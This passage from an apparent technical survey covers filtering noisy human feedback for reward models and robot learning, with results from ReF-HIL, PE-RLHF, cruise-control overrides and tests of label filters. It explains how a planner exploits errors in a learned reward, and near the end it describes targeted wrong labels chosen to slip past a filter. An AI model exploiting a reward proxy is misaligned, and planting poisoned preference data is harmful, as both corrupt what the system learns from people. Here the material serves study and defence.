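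Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, measured this effect on a robot that routes two branches of a cable. They compared the value estimates along a successful 57-step run with the rewards the robot went on to collect. After about five minutes of training, an ordinary value function was off by 0.648 on average, mostly because it badly undervalued the early steps. Their version was off by 0.136. These figures come from one run they selected, but the ordinary estimates were still too low along much of the route after 45–55 minutes.

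ReF-HIL learns a separate reference value from successful human control and uses it as a floor. If I is the reference value of a human-like action and B is the robot's current estimate for the same action, training adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\; I - B)^2$$

With a reference of 0.7, an estimate of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.16, while an estimate of 0.9 incurs none. The robot is therefore penalized only for rating an action as worse than the human record suggests. When a person takes over, the method also ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below the human-like action. To keep the reference from becoming too optimistic, the operators mark states from which the robot can't recover, and both value functions learn a fixed failure value for those states.

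The method also sets a boundary around the actions that people have taken in similar states. The robot follows its value estimates within that boundary, with no penalty for differing from the person, but training pulls it back if it goes outside.

Luo and colleagues gave four methods the same 20 demonstrations per task and the same schedule of updates. The entries are success rates over 60 episodes without human help.

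| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 100% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Fitting a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Routing two cable branches | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18–63 minutes of active training. The 60 episodes test a single trained controller, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. HIL-SERL stores human actions as training data without filtering them. Its low scores may partly reflect the short training time, since it has done well on other real-world tasks.

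HG-DAgger, which copies every takeover, was the best of the other methods in Luo and colleagues' tests, but doing so did more harm than good in *ROVE*'s tests. The results differ possibly because Luo and colleagues' operators steered an ordinary robot arm with a hand controller, which is much easier than operating a humanoid. Where takeovers are mostly clean, copying them all is a reasonable baseline, and a value filter is useful only if it performs better.

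Without the reference values and the ranking of the robot's earlier actions, success at cable routing fell from 95.0% to 46.7%. The fence helped on four tasks, but removing it raised success at fitting the gear from 95% to 100% and halved the time taken. People's corrections on that task may have been inconsistent, and the fence kept the robot close to them. In a separate cable test, with one training run per version, Luo and colleagues kept the fence but penalised any departure from the human-like action inside it. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it.

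### Falling back on a driver model

Driving offers another reference, because traffic engineers have long had formulas for how a sensible driver behaves. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, used two of them in a method called PE-RLHF. The intelligent driver model sets the car's acceleration:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\eta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

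Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the model's safe gap. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, with a desired speed of 30 m/s, a safe gap of 32 metres and η = 4. It accelerates at 55% of its maximum if the gap is 64 metres, and slows slightly if the gap is 32 metres. A companion model, MOBIL, determines when the car changes lanes.

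When a person takes over, PE-RLHF estimates the value of the person's action and of the driver model's action. The car carries out the one with the higher estimate and learns from it. If a tired supervisor steers around a roadblock and then keeps drifting towards the edge of the road, the driver model should take control before the car goes off it.

Huang and colleagues present a theorem that this mixture earns at least as much reward as the driver model alone, however bad the human feedback becomes. This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The value estimates have to be right about which action is better, but they come from networks trained on a limited set of warm-up drives. Averaging several networks removes some random error, but they all share the same gaps in their data. The estimates also have to account for switching between the person's plan and the driver model's. If the person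 would pass a slow lorry on the left and the driver model on the right, either plan may be safe, but changing from one to the other halfway may not be. The theorem also covers only the mixture that drives during takeovers, while the finished car uses a learned controller that may not have copied the mixture accurately.

The floor can also be low. In the simulated test drives, the driver model often got stuck behind broken-down cars and traffic cones.

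| Controller | Success rate | Collision cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Driver model alone | 31% | 0.49 |
| Trained with takeovers but no driver model | 73% | 1.48 |
| PE-RLHF | 85% | 0.47 |

The car learned from takeovers to get past obstacles, and the driver model reduced how often it hit them. The middle row comes from a single training run. HAIM-DRL, an earlier takeover method without a driver model from the same group, also succeeded 85% of the time but had a collision cost of 0.76, so the driver model seems to help mainly with safety.

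The study also compared skilled supervisors with novices who had less than an hour's practice in the simulator. With the novices, total collision cost during training was 35 for PE-RLHF and 166 for HACO, which learns from takeovers without a driver model. With the skilled supervisors, the figures were 17 and 37. The fallback helped more when the human input was worse, as intended. Part of the reduction came from the driver model replacing bad human actions on the spot, which makes training safer whether or not the car learns more from it.

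### Overrides that report only one complaint

All these methods judge the takeovers that people make, so they can't recover complaints that the controls never recorded. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. When the driver presses the throttle, the car accelerates and cruise control resumes afterwards, but pressing the brake switches cruise control off. Every override in their data is a throttle press, so the overrides can only show complaints that the car was too slow.

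One experienced driver made three round trips on a French motorway and overtook 223 times. On one trip the driver could not override cruise control, on another drove without it, and on the third could override it. Xu and colleagues trained their system on the 88 overtakes without cruise control and the 52 in which the driver overrode it. They left out the other 83, including those on the third trip in which the driver did not override cruise control.

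| | Strong or moderate acceleration | Almost no acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without cruise control | 27 (31%) | 61 (69%) |
| Throttle overrides | 49 (94%) | 3 (6%) |

When driving freely, this driver accelerated in less than a third of overtakes, but the overrides alone would suggest that the driver nearly always wants to accelerate. Some of the difference is genuine, because the overrides happened mostly when the car was stuck close behind a slower one. The rest arises because throttle overrides can't record overtakes in which the driver didn't want to accelerate. Xu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including the free driving. They argue that overtakes the driver accepted without overriding don't reveal what the driver wanted, whereas Expert Intervention Learning would count each one as evidence that cruise control was good enough.

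Their system chose the right type of acceleration for 89% of the test overtakes, and its predictions moved away from cruise control's and towards the drivers' overrides. This shows that the system can imitate the overrides, but not that drivers would prefer the result. A simulator study of how people respond to it had only begun.

Suppose cruise control is too slow on 30 of 100 overtakes, too fast on 20 and about right on 50. A log of only throttle presses contains 30 corrections, all for more speed. A car that learns from them accelerates harder everywhere, and the log then shows fewer overrides even if the car is now too fast on 40 overtakes. To detect this, the developer also has to record brake presses and accepted overtakes. The developer then has to filter out unrelated brake presses, since a driver may also brake for other reasons, such as a motorway exit.

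## Testing a filter and recognising when it does harm

A filter's statistics, like those from a log of overrides, can improve while the system gets worse, so the developer has to test the filter before relying on it.

### An example with 10,000 labels

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 preference labels are wrong. A filter catches 80% of the wrong labels and also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Before filtering | Discarded | After filtering |
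|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Correct labels | 8,000 | 800 | 7,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Share wrong | 20% | 67% | 5.3% |

A third of the discarded labels are correct, but the filter still looks worthwhile. By the earlier measure for random errors, the data were worth 3,600 correct labels before filtering and are worth about 6,100 afterwards. The same filter helps much less on a cleaner dataset. If only 500 labels are wrong, it discards 1,350 labels, 70% of them correct, and the value rises only from 8,100 to about 8,250.

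Now suppose 1,000 of the labels, all correct, come from people who are still learning English and prefer short, plain answers. Most other raters like more detail, so these labels look surprising, and the filter discards 800 correct labels, 700 of them from the learners. The error rate after filtering is still 5.3%, but the learners' share of the data falls from 10% to 4%.

Losing these labels changes what the reward model learns. Suppose fluent readers gave another 2,000 correct labels on the same kind of comparison, all preferring the detailed answer. Filtering then reduces the plain answer's share of wins from 33% to 13%, and the reward gap in favour of detail grows from 0.69 to about 1.9. The 300 remaining labels for the plain answer are probably the least distinctive ones, from comparisons where fluent readers would have liked the plain answer too. An assistant trained on this reward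 model will have little incentive to answer a learner plainly.

### Testing from cheapest to most expensive

The developer should start by having a reviewer check 100 random discards mixed with 100 labels that the filter kept. The reviewer judges each pair without seeing the recorded label or the filter's decision. In the example, about 67 of the discarded labels should turn out to be wrong. About 29 will come from the English learners, who supplied only 10% of the data, so the reviewer should note who gave each label. A fluent reviewer may well call the learners' labels errors, which is a reason to include a reviewer who is learning English.

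Next, the developer counts hits and false alarms on a clean set that was not used to build the filter or choose its threshold. With 80 wrong labels and 320 correct ones, the filter should catch about 64 and wrongly flag about 32. The developer also splits the false alarms by group, because the overall rate of 10% may seem acceptable even when one group's rate is much higher. Here, the filter flags 28 of the learners' 40 correct labels but only 4 of the other 280.

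The developer then needs a fair comparison, because deleting data can change the results even if the choice of items is poor. *MM-DataLoop* (2026) removed 9,967 flagged examples from the training data of a model that answers questions about images, and the average benchmark score rose from 62.46 to 62.95. Three random deletions of the same size averaged 62.74, and the best of them reached 62.93. More than half of the gain therefore also appeared with random deletion, and the rest is within the variation between runs. (These examples were question-and-answer data, not preference labels.)

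When a filter is tested against random deletion, both have to remove the same amount of data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, filtered out conversations that might teach a language model to misbehave. Their filter beat deleting a random half of the data on all four models tested, but results were mixed when the random deletion removed as much data as the filter. A stricter comparison would also match the discarded examples by topic and answer length, to check whether the filter does more than remove long answers.

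The fourth step is to retrain on each version of the data, from the same starting weights and with the same settings. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, did this with about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10% that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised a small reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5% over training on the full dataset. That beat random deletion, but the gain over the full dataset was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, as in their study, a measured accuracy of 60% could be off by three points. Testing both models on the same pairs makes a small gain easier to detect. If the models disagree on 10% of the pairs, a gain of 1.5 points needs about 1,700 pairs to reach statistical significance.

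Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also removed the examples that looked most helpful. Removing the top 30% lowered accuracy to about 56% with influence functions and to chance with gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out the curvature term H. Other developers could run the same test on their own filters. If deleting the items a filter rates most helpful does no more harm than deleting random ones, its scores probably mean little. But passing this test isn't enough, because gradient similarity passed it and was still about as poor as random choice at finding harmful labels.

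The last step is to test the behaviour of the finished system. Chen and colleagues' filter did well on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the measured increase in misbehaviour was 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped. *PRISM* (2026), a data-selection method unrelated to the dataset of the same name, measures how often a retrained model is dishonest when the filter keeps from 10% to 100% of the data. Testing this range also shows whether a result holds at only one threshold.

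### Why random flips are an easy test

Researchers often test filters by flipping labels at random, but these errors are unusually easy to find. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer a probability of 0.95 on clear pairs and 0.55 on close ones. A wrong label has a loss of 3.0 on a clear pair but only 0.80 on a close one, where a correct label has a loss of 0.60. A filter that removes labels with a loss above 1.2 catches every error on the clear pairs and none on the close ones. If half the pairs are clear, it catches half of the random flips, but it catches only a fifth of human errors if people make four fifths of them on close pairs.

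Tests with random flips also leave out honest disagreement. A program first gives every pair its true label, so any label that contradicts it is an error, and the test doesn't penalize a filter for rejecting unusual opinions. The researchers also know the flip rate and can set the threshold to match it. Errors that depend on the items, like those in Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, are a harder test.

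A more realistic test would plant wrong labels where the audit found real errors to be most common, for example on close pairs or among new raters. The developer should also include some unusual labels that experts have confirmed as correct, and count how many the filter discards.

### What a planner does with the remaining errors

Even a reward model that agrees with almost every label can lead to bad behaviour, because a planner, like reinforcement learning, selects for whatever the model overrates. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this effect on simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

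Their controller uses MPC, starting from a policy copied from demonstrations. At each step it creates 256 random variations on the policy's plan, scores them with the reward model, averages them with more weight on higher-scoring plans, and carries out the first action of the result. A gentle search weights all the plans almost equally, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to the plan with the highest score.

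One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm and a drawer, without knowing which clip had earned more reward. The labels matched the true order on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could decide, and the reward model reached 97% accuracy on labels held back from training.

| Controller | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
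| Gentle search with the learned reward | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search with the learned reward | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

The learned reward model had passed the usual accuracy test, but hard search against it made a controller that had always opened the drawer fail every time. The arm typically pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

The usual test, accuracy on held-back labels, fails because those labels compare recorded clips, whereas the planner has to rank 256 variations on one plan. A reward model trained on 500 computer-generated labels was 88% accurate on held-back pairs, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If the scores and returns are roughly normally distributed, the model orders about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, which is barely better than chance.

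Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how far the reward model can mislead the planner. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans,

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma_e \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

The gains are relative to the average proposal, and σₑ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the proposals. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σₑ is 0.5. Using the best 64 of 256 proposals gives a predicted gain of about 1.3, which could be off by up to 0.9, so some gain is certain. Using only the best proposal raises the predicted gain to about 2.8, but it could be off by up to 8.

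Harder search improved results on a window-opening task with every number of labels tested, so it doesn't always do harm. All the tasks were simulated, and the human labels came only from the two researchers, so the size of the effect on real robots is unknown.

The most effective remedy was to label the planner's own behaviour. With 500 computer-generated labels, hard search had a return of 504 on the drawer task. Using half of those labels on runs by the planner raised the return to 834.

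Bakshi and Bose also used rankings of 100 pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how hard the planner could safely search. When the rankings came from the true reward, the robot kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return on two tasks. When they came from the researcher who had labelled the training data, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked the proposals. Correcting for the many ties also fixed the problem, so bias shared with the reward model may not fully explain the failures. Even so, someone other than the original labeller should rank the test proposals.

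### Silencing legitimate disagreement

A label that contradicts the majority isn't necessarily wrong, though many filters assume it is. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements between annotators by hand, according to their causes. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of these disagreements, respectively, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 53 words or 356. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, but carelessness can't explain most of the disagreements.

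Majority labels leave annotators' disagreements out of the reward model's training data. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on majority labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

Critics object that filtering silences some groups more than others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that models can predict the majority's preferences well but mispredict those of minority annotators. Filtering by consistency is also a choice about whose views count, since it reportedly changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in Ghafouri and colleagues' study.

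Some labels carry no information. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. In the repeated ratings from Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, one person's two scores for the same answer could be up to 90 points apart, and keeping both wouldn't protect anyone's opinion. Discarding disputed items can also be reasonable when the task has explicit criteria. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree which output met a written criterion.

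A much higher false-alarm rate for one group, as with the English learners, is a warning sign. To find out why, the developer can ask the same people to repeat 100 of the group's discarded comparisons, as in the audit. The filter is deleting stable opinions if 90 of the answers stay the same, and guesses if only about 50 do. A stable opinion can still break the written policy, for instance if a rater always prefers instructions for getting into someone else's email. The developer should then reject the label because it breaks the policy, not because it is unusual.

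Reward models can represent stable disagreements. Zhang and colleagues train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues' reliability-guided method does the opposite, giving more weight to pairs with a strong consensus.

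*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns several preferences at once for simulated driving and robot tasks. The program represents each movement as a list of numbers and, for each comparison, subtracts the losing movement's numbers from the winning movement's. It then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. One direction might be speed, and the program keeps its opposite too, because some people want to go slower. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the program gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers. It doesn't need to know who gave the original labels, and Kalra and colleagues report that it predicted new users' preferences better than an earlier method that did. However, a group of saboteurs with a consistent aim could also produce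 a direction.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps the group's labels that contradict a general reward model and removes those that agree, which leaves a third to a half of the data. This raises the proportion of labels that reflect the group's distinctive views, but also the proportion that are mistakes. If 10% of the group's labels are flipped at random and a third of the data remains, about 21% of the remaining labels are wrong. Developers should therefore remove unstable labels before using this kind of filter.

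### Deleting hard and rare cases

Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment also shows the value of hard cases. The labeller couldn't decide 55 of the 300 pairs, and the reward model treated these as ties. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they dropped 55 random pairs. But when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and put the rest in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer. Both deletions were the same size, so the damage came from losing the close comparisons.

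Recording these pairs as ties hadn't worked either, because the planner needed data on which movement was slightly better. The remedy is a better measurement, which for a robot could come from a second camera angle or a sensor that measures how far the drawer has moved. For text, it could come from an expert with time to check the facts.

The loss of rare cases is hard to notice because it barely changes the overall statistics. For example, a filter might remove 30 of a dataset's 50 labels about drug doses. A developer can detect this by comparing the topics of the discarded labels with those of the full dataset, and by testing the retrained model separately on hard and rare questions. If accuracy rises on easy questions but falls on hard or rare ones, the filter is removing the wrong labels. One solution is to limit how many labels the filter may remove from any topic and send any others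 it flags to a reviewer.

### Confirming the model's own mistakes

A filter that relies on the reward model can reinforce the model's mistakes and, within a few rounds, turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Suppose raters are evenly split on 100 pairs of short and long answers, and the model slightly favours short ones. Each round, the filter removes the 20% of remaining labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, and the model trains on the rest. Short answers are preferred in 50 of the 80 labels left after one round, 50 of 64 after two, and 50 of 51 after three. The speed limit fitted to overly cautious operators had a similar flaw, because the behaviour used to set the limit was then judged acceptable by it.

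Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *WorldPM* that filtering can make a new model copy the old one's judgments. They built preference labels from votes on internet forums and removed those that an existing reward model contradicted. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4% with Quora labels, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% with labels from StackExchange, a stricter forum. They also trained a model only on the labels the filter had rejected most strongly. It was right 15.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would give 84.2%, about as good as training on the labels the filter kept. They conclude that the rejected labels are just as coherent and that developers should treat such contradictions as genuine preferences.

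The warning is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that the rejected labels are genuine preferences, because random labels would produce the same pattern. If every forum label came from a coin toss, the filter would keep the half that matched the old reward model. A new model trained on that half would learn to imitate the old one, and a model trained on the rejected half would learn the opposite preferences.

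A useful control is to shuffle the labels at random, run the filter and retrain. If the result is nearly as good as with the real labels, the improvement comes mostly from the filter's model, not from the human feedback. This may explain some of the large gain on Quora.

Li and colleagues saw a possible case of self-confirmation in their tests on a simulated running robot. SURF, which adds labels produced by its own reward model, often did worst of the four methods they compared. They suggest that it amplifies errors in the original labels.

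A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When Liu and colleagues asked people to check the labels that two ordinary reward models would reverse, people agreed with 57% of the first model's reversals and 61% of the second's. Combining the two models gave 60%, no better than the second model alone. People agreed much more often with the reversals from Liu and colleagues' human-guided pair, and the researchers take this as evidence that their filter reduces systematic errors instead of amplifying them.

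A developer can recognise self-confirmation when the labels agree with the model more after each round but accuracy on the clean set doesn't improve. To limit the problem, the developer should have the filter rescore all the original labels in every round, so that labels discarded earlier can return. The developer can also exempt a random 5% of the data from filtering and have people check it.

### When people know the rule

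A filter changes raters' incentives once they know how it works. If they lose pay when their labels contradict the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will choose. Agreement then rises, but the labels contain less information about what each rater thinks. If agreement improves after a new rule but accuracy on hidden items with known answers doesn't, raters may be guessing the majority's choice. Paying them for accuracy on those items instead of for agreement removes much of the incentive to guess.

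A saboteur can choose errors that the filter is unlikely to notice. Li and colleagues tested RIME with targeted errors, which were wrong labels that the reward model already found plausible. With 40% of labels wrong, the running robot scored 26 with targeted errors and 309 with random ones. With 30% wrong, a four-legged robot scored 85 with targeted errors and 313 with random ones. But a walking robot did better with targeted errors at every noise rate. The researchers chose these errors using the correct answers and the reward model's predictions, which a real attacker may not have.

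The overall noise rate can stay low during an attack, so the developer should look for sudden changes on one topic, or for groups of new accounts that always agree. Honest minorities also agree with one another, as the English learners did, so a person should examine the accounts before removing their labels. Several unrelated checks are harder to get past than a single threshold, especially if the clean set stays secret. The developer can also limit how many labels each account contributes. With a limit of 10 in a dataset of 10,000, an attacker who wants to control 5% of the labels needs 50 accounts.
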